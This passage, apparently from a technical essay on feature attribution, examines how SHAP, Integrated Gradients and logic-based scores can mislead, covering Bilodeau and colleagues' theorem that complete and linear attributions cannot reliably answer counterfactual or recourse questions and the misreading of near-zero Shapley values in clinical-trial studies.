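The programme's remedy is to keep the Shapley value but change the value function, so that a group of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the surcharge example, the guarantee is sufficient alone and collateral isn't, so the guarantee scores 1 and collateral scores 0.

Contributions can't cancel in this game. Adding a feature to a sufficient group leaves the group sufficient, so every contribution is 0 or 1. A feature scores zero only if it never makes an insufficient group sufficient, which is exactly when it is irrelevant.

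These corrected scores lose some of the information in the original ones. They always sum to 1, and they would be the same if the surcharge for having neither form of security were 400 points instead of 4. They also have no sign, so the guarantee's score doesn't show whether the guarantee raised or lowered the surcharge. A lender couldn't use them to divide a difference in price among the features.

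The all-or-nothing value function also treats all insufficient groups alike. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, propose a finer measure called AxFi. It starts from *contrastive explanations*, which are minimal sets of features that could change the prediction if their values changed. In their example with three features, no single change alters the prediction, but changing two can:

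- Features 1 and 2 can alter it in one way.
- Features 1 and 3 can alter it in four ways.
- Features 2 and 3 can alter it in two ways.

AxFi divides each pair's count equally between its members and then divides each feature's total by the number of pairs. The scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1. All three features are relevant, yet changing only the top-ranked one would achieve nothing. An applicant therefore can't infer from a positive score of this kind that changing one entry will help.

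Computing either kind of score can be hard. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Computing any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also identify the relevant ones, so it must be at least as hard. Huang and colleagues can compute AxFi quickly for single decision trees. For boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, computing AxFi on a vehicle dataset took several hundred thousand times as long as computing SHAP.

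A program called nuSHAP, from *The Explanation Game* (2025), avoids some of this computation by estimating the corrected scores from randomly chosen orders of features. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which weakens the guarantee considerably. A group of features passes the check automatically if no other input in the sample has the same values for those features. If every measurement in the data is unique, each feature counts as sufficient alone, so all features get the same score. Conditional SHAP failed in the same way on the diabetes data.

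Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small iris dataset, 0.37 on census data and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the most significant findings of the many studies that rely on SHAP should be reassessed. The comparison shows that the two programs often rank features differently, but it can't show which ranking is right, because nuSHAP's definition of importance is itself in dispute. Marques-Silva (2026) maintained the group's position on SHAP in a July conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, subtitled "From SHAP to nuSHAP".

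### What a zero tells its reader

One defense of the scores is that logical relevance and average contribution are different quantities, so a disagreement between them is not an error in either. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, suggest reading SHAP's scores as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output. On that reading, the guarantee's score of zero is correct, because the guarantee brought a fee and removed a penalty, and its equal shares of the two cancel. But this is an odd comparison because, as Kumar and colleagues note, there may be no input whose output equals the average. Here the average is 1.5, which no borrower pays.

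Relevance is also an imperfect standard. It ignores how much and how often a feature changes the prediction, so a feature that changes it in one combination out of a million is as relevant as one that changes it in half of them. Relevance also covers every combination of values, including impossible ones such as the never-married husband in the census data. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) calls importance "inherently subjective". For example, one analyst predicting house prices may want to give less credit to surface area because the number of rooms carries much of the same information, and another may not.

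The reply therefore justifies the arithmetic, but not the usual inference that a feature with a score of zero makes no difference. The researchers who studied clinical trial rules made that inference. The borrower would too, and would keep paying for a guarantee that costs a point more than going without it.

Near-zero scores on real data raise the same concern. Huang and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict reoffending from 15 features. For one person, SHAP, AxFi and an older logic-based score agreed on the four most important features, though not on their order. But SHAP's scores for marital status and for whether the crime was against a person were close to zero, while the two logic-based scores for these features were "not very low". SHAP may have identified the main reasons correctly, but a reader couldn't safely conclude that the tree ignored the features with near-zero scores.

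Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study they cite, managers immediately judged a model useful because some of its highly weighted features matched their business intuitions.

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over many inputs and discard the feature if the average is small. An average of zero can justify this under the right conditions. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove that if a feature's random-baseline score is zero for every possible combination of the features' values, the model does not depend on that feature. So cancellation can hide a feature the model uses at some inputs, but not at every possible input. In the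 surcharge example, the guarantee's score is zero for borrowers with collateral, but −1 or +1 for borrowers without it.

In the proof, the feature's score is the difference between two averages, one over groups that contain the feature and one over groups that don't. The second average can't depend on the feature's value. If the score is always zero, the two averages are equal, so the first can't depend on that value either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this is possible only if the model ignores the feature.

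The theorem requires zeros on all combinations of feature values, so checking the real data is not enough when features are dependent. In one constructed model, the data lie on a ring, and one feature scores zero at every point on the ring even though the model uses it there. SHAP's averages include the model's values off the ring, which hide its use of the feature. An easy remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. A small average score on the shuffled data provably means that dropping the feature has little effect on the model's output on that data. This result helps an analyst who wants to simplify a model, but not a borrower who has only a single score of zero.

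### Averaging over cases that do not apply

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the misleading scores to averaging over all groups of features, and argues that some of those groups should not count. In the surcharge example, collateral contributes −1 when it comes first, but that contribution is due entirely to loans without a guarantee, and this borrower has a guarantee.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026) give a related reason in *Regional Explanations*. Game theorists usually assume that adding a player never lowers a group's worth. The value function for a single prediction breaks this assumption because the model's average output can rise or fall as more features become known. Features' contributions can then have opposite signs and cancel.

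Measures of importance for a whole population can avoid this. One defines the worth of a group of features as the share of the output's variance they explain. Adding a feature never lowers this share. For the surcharges, this measure attributes one third of the variance to the guarantee and two thirds to collateral. Neither share is zero, but they describe borrowers in general and can't show that the collateral has no effect for this borrower.

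Amoukou and Brunel also show that SHAP can credit features from a part of the model that doesn't apply to the input. Suppose a lender uses one scorecard for employees and another for the self-employed, and only the second includes savings. An employee's savings would be worth 20 points more than average on the second scorecard. If half of all applicants are self-employed and the features are independent, SHAP gives the employee 5 points for savings. This is because savings comes before employment status in half of the orders, where it gets 10 points because there is still a 50% chance that the second scorecard applies, and it gets zero in the other half.

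They prove a general formula for models that are linear within box-shaped regions, again assuming independent features. They suggest that ReLU networks, which are also piecewise linear, have the same problem. A network's regions are generally not boxes, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the regions' shape. Their broader statement that SHAP gives importance to features with no influence on the output needs qualifying, because savings do influence the output for other applicants. When features are independent, a feature that the model never uses still scores zero, as the dummy axiom requires.

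Giving savings 5 points makes sense if the lender wants to know how the applicant's data changed its expectations, because savings would have been informative before the lender knew the applicant was an employee. But if the applicant wants to know which entries affected the decision, savings should get zero. Amoukou and Brunel want to answer the second question. They propose grouping inputs for which the same features matter, then measuring how much accuracy drops in each group when a new model can't use the feature.

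### Additive scores for models that do not add

Kumar and colleagues argue that part of the problem comes from the additivity axiom, which game theorists have called "not nearly so innocent" as the symmetry and dummy axioms. Additivity suits models that are themselves sums, such as linear models.

For products, the scores can be much less informative. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, its expected output is zero until every feature is known. Whichever feature comes last therefore gets credit for the whole output, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. If three features have values 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature scores about 6.7. But raising the first feature by 1 would add 20 to the output, and raising the third by 1 would add only 2. Equal scores are defensible if the point is that all three features were necessary,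 but they don't help someone decide which feature to change.

A score can mislead in this way even when the model has only one feature, so there is no credit to divide. In another example from Kumar and colleagues, the model is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x scores +2. Since x is above average and its score is positive, the person might try to raise x further, but that would lower the output, because 2 is the model's maximum.

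Ancona and colleagues defined a test for the mismatch between additive scores and interacting features. An attribution satisfies *sensitivity-n* if, for every group of n features, the group's scores sum to the change in output when those features return to the baseline. This differs from the sensitivity axiom, which requires only a non-zero score. When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness. When n = 1, it requires each feature's score to equal its leave-one-out score.

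No attribution of the surcharges can satisfy this condition for every n, for the same reason that none can for the lender's penalty for combining low income with high debt. If the baseline borrower has neither form of security, removing the guarantee alone lowers the surcharge by 1 and removing collateral alone changes nothing, but removing both raises the surcharge by 3.

Ancona and colleagues' proof relies on the same kind of conflict between single and joint removals. They state the result for linear models because it covers five methods at once. For Integrated Gradients or leave-one-out alone, curvature isn't a problem as long as features don't interact. For example, for the function x₁² + x₂² with a baseline of zero, both methods give the features scores of x₁² and x₂², which match the effect of removing either feature or both.

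They also measured how far real networks depart from this ideal. For each of about a thousand inputs per dataset, they drew 100 random groups of features of a given size and correlated the groups' total scores with the effects of removing them. Leave-one-out did best for very small groups, but in every experiment its correlation fell as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients was better at capturing the joint effects of many features.

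On one network for handwritten digits, removing the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had the larger effect. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent scores, and the correlation was near its maximum for almost every group size. That network was close to linear, with each word contributing to the output almost independently of the others.

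## The theorem that complete and linear attributions do not settle counterfactual questions

The misleading scores described so far come from particular methods on particular models, so a better rule for dividing credit might avoid them. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about a whole class of rules, including Integrated Gradients and the random-baseline version of SHAP. The theorem concerns counterfactual questions, which are questions about what the model would output if a feature of this input had a different value. When the question is about nearby values, a user who sees only the scores from a method in this class can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss.

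### An explanation as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues hold that understanding a black-box model isn't well defined until someone names a concrete task. In their framework, the task is to choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near an input x. The user picks a feature j and a radius δ, and asks whether and how the output changes as feature j varies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. For example, someone advising a refused loan applicant needs to know whether the output rises or falls over that range, while someone checking for a watermark that the model should ignore needs to know whether the output changes at all.

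In statistics, one description is called the null hypothesis and the other the alternative. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant over the range, and the alternative is that it varies substantially. The user can't look inside the model or run it on other inputs, so they must choose between the hypotheses using only the attribution scores. A rule for making this choice is called a test. For example, a test could be "Choose the alternative if the score is above 0.5 or below −0.5". A test may also involve chance, so in general it is a function h that takes the scores and returns a probability of choosing the alternative.

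Let F₀ be the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true, and F₁ the set for which the alternative is true. Two numbers describe how good a test is:

- The *worst-case true-negative rate* is the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f)) over all models f in F₀, where φ(f) is the list of scores for f. It is the probability of a correct answer on the model in F₀ that the test handles worst.
- The *worst-case true-positive rate* is the lowest value of h(φ(f)) over all models f in F₁.

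A perfect test has a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate of 1. A user could also ignore the scores and choose the alternative hypothesis with probability q, which Bilodeau and colleagues call random guessing. The true-positive rate is then q and the true-negative rate is 1 − q, so they sum to 1 for any q. Both rates matter because either one is easy to raise alone. Guessing with q = 0.99 detects nearly every model that uses the watermark, but it also flags 99% of the models that ignore it.

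The standard is strict, because a test that is right about 999 models in F₁ and always wrong about one more has a worst-case true-positive rate of zero. The argument for it is that the user has a single model to explain and doesn't know in advance whether that model is the exception.

### What the theorem assumes

The attribution method must be complete, so its scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is a random draw from the baseline distribution. It must also be linear in a limited sense. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions,

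f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

then feature j must get the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model.

Ordinary linearity and the dummy axiom together imply this, because the other terms do not depend on feature j and so contribute nothing to its score. But the limited version also covers some methods that violate ordinary linearity. On a sum of one-feature functions, any path method gives feature j a score of fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ), whatever path it takes. The theorem therefore applies to every path method, including Guided IG and Geodesic IG, whose paths depend on the model.

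The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP when features are dependent, because the method can then credit a feature for terms that don't contain it, as it did with the unused feature in the y² example.

The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of x, so that P(|Xⱼ − xⱼ| > δ) > 0. If the baseline is a single input, its value for feature j must be more than δ away from xⱼ. This condition is necessary. Suppose x = 1, δ = 0.1 and the baseline is 0.95, which is inside the neighbourhood. A model with a slope of 5 in the neighbourhood gives a score of 0.25, and one with a slope of −5 gives −0.25, so the sign of the score shows which way the output moves.

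Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough. Let g be a function on the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ that represents one of the behaviours the user wants to tell apart. The class must contain models that follow g inside the interval and continue outside it in straight lines. For any slope a, it should be possible to have

fⱼ(z) = g(z) for z inside the interval

fⱼ(z) = g(e) + a × |z − e| for z outside it

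where e is the end of the interval nearest to z. ReLU networks can represent such functions whenever g is itself piecewise linear. If g is a straight line, the whole function has only two bends, so even a very small network is enough. A class that contains only linear models doesn't meet this condition, because a linear model can't bend at the edge of the neighbourhood.

### Different slopes with the same score

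The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1. Every complete method then gives that feature the full difference, f(1) − f(0). Each of the five models in the table is linear between the values shown. The neighbourhood of x runs from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Slope near x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +5 | 1 |
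| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +5 | −9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +5 | 0 |

Models A and B make the same prediction, and the feature's score is 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output by five units per unit of the feature and lowers B's at the same rate. The feature also scores 1 in model D, where small changes to it do not affect the output.

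Conversely, models A, C and E are identical throughout the neighbourhood, but their scores are 1, −9 and 0. The models differ only in their output at the baseline, which is far from x. Model E's score would mislead someone who reads a zero as a sign that a feature doesn't matter, because the model's output is steep at x.

Together with the prediction f(1) = 1, a score of 1 implies that the output at the baseline is 0. It does not determine how f behaves between the baseline and x, including its slope as the input reaches x.

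### From equal scores to the bound

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output falls near x and the alternative is that it rises. Any test that uses only the scores has the same information about A and B, so it chooses "rises" with the same probability q for both. It is right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. The worst-case rates can't be higher than these, so

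worst-case true-positive rate + worst-case true-negative rate ≤ 1

This is the theorem's main inequality. No test does better than random guessing on this measure, and a badly chosen test can do worse.

Any single pair of models like A and B would be enough to prove the inequality, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every score. They construct models that combine any behaviour near x with any score by adjusting the slope outside the neighbourhood. A score of 8, for example, is therefore not safe evidence of a rising output.

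With the functions described above, the average output over the baseline distribution is C + a × D. Here C is what the average would be if the model were flat outside the neighbourhood. D is the average distance by which baseline values overshoot the neighbourhood, with values inside it counting as zero. By completeness, the score is g(xⱼ) − C − a × D. To get a score of s, one sets

a = (g(xⱼ) − C − s) / D

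which is possible because the baseline puts weight outside the neighbourhood, so D is positive. For model A, g(1) = 1, C = 0.5 and D = 0.9. A score of 1 requires a ≈ −0.56, which brings the output down from 0.5 at the edge of the neighbourhood to 0 at the baseline. A score of −9 requires a ≈ 10.6, which takes it up to 10 and produces model C.

So no score is reliable evidence of how a model behaves near x. Whenever a test based on the scores gives the right answer about one model, it gives the wrong answer about another model that has the same scores and is about as simple. Knowing exactly how a model behaves near x is also not enough to work out the score.

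### More features and other baselines

With several features, the proof uses sums of one-feature functions. Linearity and completeness then fix every score:

φₖ = fₖ(xₖ) − E[fₖ(Xₖ)]

Suppose a two-feature model adds A's function of the first feature to −2 times the second. At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 1), the scores are 1 and −4. Replacing A with B leaves the scores, the prediction and the baseline output unchanged, so a user who knows all of them still cannot tell A from B.

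These models contain no interactions between features. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ only when features interact, so choosing one over the other does not affect the proof. The proof would also hold for any future rule that handles interactions better but keeps completeness and linearity.

The assumption about rich models is more demanding when the baseline distribution is close to x. Suppose 99% of baseline values are exactly 1 and 1% are 0. The score is then 0.01 × (1 − f(0)), so a score of 1 requires an output of −99 at the baseline value of 0. Such a model still exists, but it has to climb at a slope of about 110 between 0 and 0.9. Someone with reason to think the real model is never that steep could learn something from the score.

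The problem remains even when the model's slopes are limited. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that piecewise linear models with bounded slopes are enough for their result. Take the single baseline of 0 again, and suppose that no slope exceeds 5 in either direction. A model with a slope of 5 near x can have any score from −4 to 5, and one with a slope of −5 there can have any score from −5 to 4. A score of 4.5 would therefore rule out a slope of −5 near x, but any score from −4 to 4 is compatible with both slopes. The inequality still holds because one shared score is enough.

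### Why the plain gradient escapes

The plain gradient, which the sensitivity axiom excludes, is 5 for model A, −5 for model B and 0 for model D, so it can be used to answer the question that the complete methods can't. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. It depends only on the model's behaviour right at x, while a complete score for a one-feature model depends only on a difference between outputs.

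Bilodeau and colleagues use this contrast to argue that the size of the neighbourhood doesn't explain why complete and linear methods fail. Shrinking δ doesn't help these methods. A baseline outside a neighbourhood is also outside every smaller one, so the theorem still applies. They state that a test based on the gradient can be right every time in a small enough neighbourhood.

That positive statement is wrong as printed because it fixes one radius and then requires a single test to work for every differentiable model. No radius makes this possible. For a radius of 0.1, take a model whose output is 1 up to z = 1.05 and 1 + 400 × (z − 1.05)² beyond it. The model is differentiable and has zero slope at x = 1, but its output doubles to 2 by the edge of the neighbourhood. A constant model also has zero slope there, so the slope does not distinguish the two. For a smaller radius, the same example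 works if the rise starts closer to x and is steeper.

The proof in the appendix takes its radius from the definition of the derivative, so the radius depends on the model. The statement is true once the order is corrected so that the model is fixed before the radius is chosen. If a model's slope at x isn't zero, there is some distance within which small changes move the output in the direction of the slope. But the user can't tell from the gradient how large that distance is, so they can't know how big a change the answer covers.

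A limit on curvature gives a more useful version. Suppose the slope never changes faster than M per unit of the feature. A change of size t then moves the output by at most |f′(x)| × t + M × t²/2. The user wants to tell a constant model from one whose output moves by at least ε × δ somewhere in the neighbourhood. For the model that moves, this requires

|f′(x)| ≥ ε − M × δ/2

If δ is at most ε/M, the right-hand side is at least ε/2. A constant model has a slope of zero, so checking whether the slope's absolute value is at least ε/2 always gives the right answer. With M = 10 and ε = 1, the check is reliable for a radius of 0.1.

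Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, draw a similar distinction in a different way. They consider a user who knows the model's function class and its prediction at x, and then receives an explanation. They call the explanation informative if it can rule out some previously possible pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs, and uninformative if it can't, however large the sample.

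Gradients are uninformative in this sense for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the user also knows a limit on the slopes. The proof changes a model only in a tiny region around x, which can produce any permitted gradient at x without altering the outputs on the sample. If there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change, the gradient becomes informative, because a different gradient at x forces different outputs in a region around x.

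Their simplest example is a linear model, which is determined by its gradient and one prediction. But if the model can deviate even slightly from a straight line, small rapid wiggles can give it almost any slope at x, which makes the gradient uninformative. With one feature, these wiggles affect a complete score less. If the output never deviates from the line by more than 0.001, the score can't change by more than 0.002. The gradient therefore predicts the effect of a small change better than a complete score only if the model is smooth at that scale.

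Limiting the curvature helps complete methods too, but the limit has to hold over the whole distance to the baseline. In the one-feature example, a score of 1 means the slope averages 1 between 0 and 1. If the slope at x is −5 and the curvature is at most M, the average can be at most −5 + M/2. A score of 1 therefore rules out a slope of −5 only when M is below 12. The gradient gives the slope at x for any M. With M = 12, if that slope is −5, the output must keep falling for at least the next 0.4 units.

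### How much the worst case settles

One could object that the theorem is about rich classes of models and has little to do with axioms, and this objection has some merit. No short list of numbers can describe every function a neural network might compute, and the gradient also fails when the radius is fixed and the curvature has no limit. Günther and colleagues prove similar negative results for several kinds of explanation, including counterfactual examples, which show the user another input that gets a different decision.

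Their result for SHAP is closest to the theorem. They study additive models whose one-feature functions are decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP scores are uninformative even for these models, which ought to be SHAP's best case because each score equals the feature's own function at x minus its average. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs on a finite sample while keeping its SHAP scores at x unchanged. Explanations for any finite number of additional inputs don't help either.

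Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations need simple models. For single decision trees, SHAP does become informative when their depth is limited. But "informative" is a weak standard here, because an explanation meets it by ruling out anything at all. Models A and B each have only three straight pieces, and their shared score still doesn't settle whether the output rises or falls. Simplicity makes a score more likely to carry some information, but that may not be the information the user needs.

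Completeness is therefore partly responsible for this failure. For a model with one feature, it makes the score equal to the difference between the output at x and an output (or average output) elsewhere, which need not reflect the slope at x. The gradient gives that slope, and its only limitation is that it doesn't guarantee how far from x the slope holds.

The worst-case standard is a more serious limitation. The theorem assigns no probabilities to models, so it can't show how often a trained model resembles B when the user expects A. If training on loan data nearly always produced models whose output rises steadily with income, a rule of thumb based on the scores could work well in practice, even though its worst-case rates would be no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues ran separate experiments on trained networks because the proof does not settle this question. Günther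 and colleagues likewise require that the user rule models out with certainty, and leave arguments from high probability to future work.

The theorem also doesn't cover linear models. In the linear loan example, dividing debt's score by debt's distance from the baseline gives the slope, −2, which is correct for every applicant. This works because the user knows from something other than the scores that the model is linear.

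The theorem also does not cover changes large enough to reach a single baseline, because the baseline would then be inside the neighbourhood. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each score equals the effect of returning that feature to its baseline. In models A and B, for example, returning the feature from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, which is its score. When features interact, the score can differ from this effect, as it did with the surcharges for loans with neither a guarantee nor collateral.

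A user with more than one set of scores may do much better. For a second input at 1.05, the scores would be 1.25 for model A and 0.75 for model B, so the user could tell the direction. However, this works only because each score contains the model's output at the new input, which the user could have found by running the model.

On their poster, Bilodeau and colleagues contrast the theorem with a remark in the 2017 paper that Integrated Gradients can be used for "accounting the contributions of each feature". This is a little unfair, because completeness does account for the difference between two outputs, and the theorem doesn't make that accounting wrong. Günther and colleagues similarly think that explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Their warning is about high-stakes uses.

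### Two misreadings

Completeness and linearity are compatible, since Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy both. Some recent papers wrongly describe the theorem as a conflict between these axioms. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states that Bilodeau and colleagues "prove that completeness and linearity cannot coexist", and repeats the claim in its review of related work.

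The error doesn't affect Caraker and colleagues' own result, which concerns how rankings of correlated features change when a model is retrained. It may have to do with their use of "complete" to describe a ranking that orders all the features, rather than scores that sum to a difference in output.

Sarpong and Commey come closer. At one point in their survey, they list the incompatible properties as linearity, completeness and "a faithfulness-style criterion". If "faithful" means guaranteeing better-than-chance answers about small changes, the theorem shows that a complete and linear method can't be faithful for a rich class of models.

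They also conclude that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, which doesn't follow. The proof uses sums of one-feature functions, and on those models all complete and linear methods with the same baseline agree. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give models A and B a score of 1, so a user who has both explanations still can't tell whether the output rises or falls.

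## Recourse, spurious features and the evidence from trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to two practical questions. One is whether someone should raise or lower a feature to get a better output from the model. The other is whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

### The two tasks

In both tasks, f(t) is the model's output when feature j has the value t and the other features keep their values. The user wants to know how f(t) varies as t goes from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ.

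The *recourse* task asks for a direction:

- Null hypothesis: f(t) falls as t rises through this range.
- Alternative: f(t) rises as t rises through this range.

A refused loan applicant has to know both which direction to change a feature and how large a change would be enough, because the lender approves only scores of 80 or more. An explanation that can't give the direction also can't give the size of the change.

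The sign of a feature's score does not reliably show whether raising the feature would raise the output, even on the linear loan model. The refused applicant's income is 20 below the baseline, so it gets a score of −20, although a higher income would raise the output. Dividing the score by the feature's signed difference from the baseline corrects the sign on a linear model, but for richer models the theorem also covers tests that make this correction.

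The *spurious features* task asks whether the model responds at all:

- Null hypothesis: f(t) = f(xⱼ) throughout the range.
- Alternative: f(t) differs from f(xⱼ) by at least some amount ε somewhere in the range.

Models that respond by less than ε fall under neither hypothesis, so a test can give either answer about them without being counted wrong. The definition printed in the paper is slightly wrong because it requires an output of zero instead of a constant output, so a model that gives everyone 50 points would not count as ignoring the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues state the condition correctly in an earlier proposition.

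Corollary 3.9 in their paper applies the theorem to both tasks, under the same assumptions and with the same limit of 1 on the sum of the two worst-case rates. If a test detects the watermark with a probability of at least 0.9 in every model that responds to it, then for some models that don't respond to the watermark near this input, the test raises a false alarm about 90% of the time or more.

### Reading zero as "no effect" in cancer trials

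The clinical-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise is *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Liu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021). It examined which eligibility rules lung-cancer trials could relax. Its program, Trial Pathfinder, used health records to emulate completed trials under different sets of rules. For each set, it computed the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of treated patients with that of a comparison group. According to *Content Summaries of Selected Best Papers for the IMIA Yearbook 2022* (2022), the records covered 61,094 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer.

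Each rule then received a Shapley value for its contribution to the hazard ratio (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*). Liu and colleagues interpreted values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect.

A score of zero can hide effects that cancel, as with the loan guarantee. Suppose a trial has two rules, and the hazard ratio is 0.80 with both, 0.76 with either one alone and 0.80 with neither. Each rule lowers the ratio by 0.04 if it is added first and raises it by 0.04 if it is added second, so both have a Shapley value of zero. But dropping one of them would improve the ratio from 0.80 to 0.76.

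The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the study, because Bilodeau and colleagues assume that a feature can take more than a few values, whereas a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. The study still shows that researchers do draw this inference.

Liu and colleagues' practical conclusion has better support than their interpretation of the scores, because they relaxed the rules together and emulated the trials again. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the number of eligible patients doubled and the relative risk fell by 0.05. The larger pool also included more women, minority and older patients, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. These results don't depend on what a score near zero means. They support relaxing the rules as a set, but they don't show that each rule could be dropped by itself without harm.

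*Data-driven trial design* uses a similar procedure for trials in asthma and in COPD, a chronic lung disease. The researchers kept only the rules with Shapley values below zero, which left 10 for asthma and 9 for COPD. When they reran the emulation, the estimated treatment effects differed from those of the original trials by less than 10%. They call these sets optimal, but the second run shows only that they work about as well as the originals. A Shapley value averages a rule's effect over all combinations of rules, and that average can differ from the rule's effect alongside the rules that remain.

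Other medical papers describe the scores in ways that could lead readers to the same mistake. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning and non-machine learning* says a positive SHAP value means that "the feature increases risk" and a zero means no contribution. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says a positive attribution means that the feature generally increases the model's output. Both descriptions are defensible if they mean that this patient's value pushes the prediction above the average. But a clinician could easily take them to mean that lowering the measurement would lower the predicted risk, which the scores don't establish.

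### Beyond the worst case

The obvious objection to Corollary 3.9 is that it concerns the worst models in a class, and training may never produce them. Part of Bilodeau and colleagues' answer is Proposition 3.10, which estimates how often the scores mislead when someone draws models at random from a simple family. The models have one feature and the form

f(x) = a × xⁿ − x

where a is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

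Take n = 2 and an input of x = 1. Suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The output at the input is a − 1 and the average output over the baseline is 0.6a, so Integrated Gradients (IG) and SHAP both give a score of

(a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1

The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is positive when a is above 2.5. Between these values, the output rises with x but the score is negative. If a is normally distributed, it falls in this range about 30% of the time.

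For a = 1, the model is x² − x. Its output at x = 1 is 0, which is below the baseline average of 0.6, so the score is −0.6. Someone who reduced x to 0.9 because of this negative score would lower the output to −0.09, whereas increasing x would have raised it.

The error here arises because the model is curved, so its slope at 1 differs from its overall change since the baseline. Forgetting to divide by the distance isn't the cause, because x is above the baseline average.

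Bilodeau and colleagues put the probability of such a disagreement between 25% and 50%. Their proof in the appendix assumes that the baseline has mean zero, which the proposition doesn't mention. Even under that assumption, the probability can fall below 25%. With n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0, it is only 15%. With other means, the probability can be far lower. The table shows the case n = 2, in which the slope always changes sign at a = 0.5.

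| Baseline | Score at x = 1 | Score changes sign at | Signs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, mean square 0.6 | 0.4a − 1 | a = 2.5 | 30% |
| Single value, 0 | a − 1 | a = 1 | 15% |
| Single value, 0.8 | 0.36a − 0.2 | a ≈ 0.56 | 2% |
| Single value, −0.8 | 0.36a − 1.8 | a = 5 | 31% |

With a baseline of 0.8, the score covers only the short stretch from 0.8 to 1, where the slope hardly changes. With a single baseline of 0, the rate of disagreement rises with the exponent, from 15% for n = 2 to 28% for n = 6, because a higher exponent makes the curve steeper near 1.

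The proposition therefore shows that wrong signs can be common among very simple models, and that their frequency depends heavily on the baseline. It doesn't show how often they occur in practice, because a trained model's coefficients aren't drawn at random from a normal distribution.

### Tests on trained networks

To study models that training actually produces, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then computed attributions for 20 inputs. The networks were small by present standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest to anyone using much larger models.

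To find the correct answers for each feature they studied, the researchers ran the network on inputs that differed from the original only in that feature, and checked whether the output rose or fell, or whether it varied at all. They then tried 40 thresholds for turning a score into an answer. Each threshold gives a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate, which sum to 1 under random guessing.

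Bilodeau and colleagues measured both the true-positive and true-negative rates because accuracy alone can mislead. If the output rises in 80% of cases, a test that always predicts a rise is right 80% of the time without using the scores. Its true-positive rate is 1 and its true-negative rate is 0, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that SHAP and IG sometimes had accuracy above 50% for this reason.

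SHAP and IG stayed close to random guessing almost throughout. On some of the tabular tasks, three methods that are not complete did better:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around the input

On the image datasets, every method was near chance.

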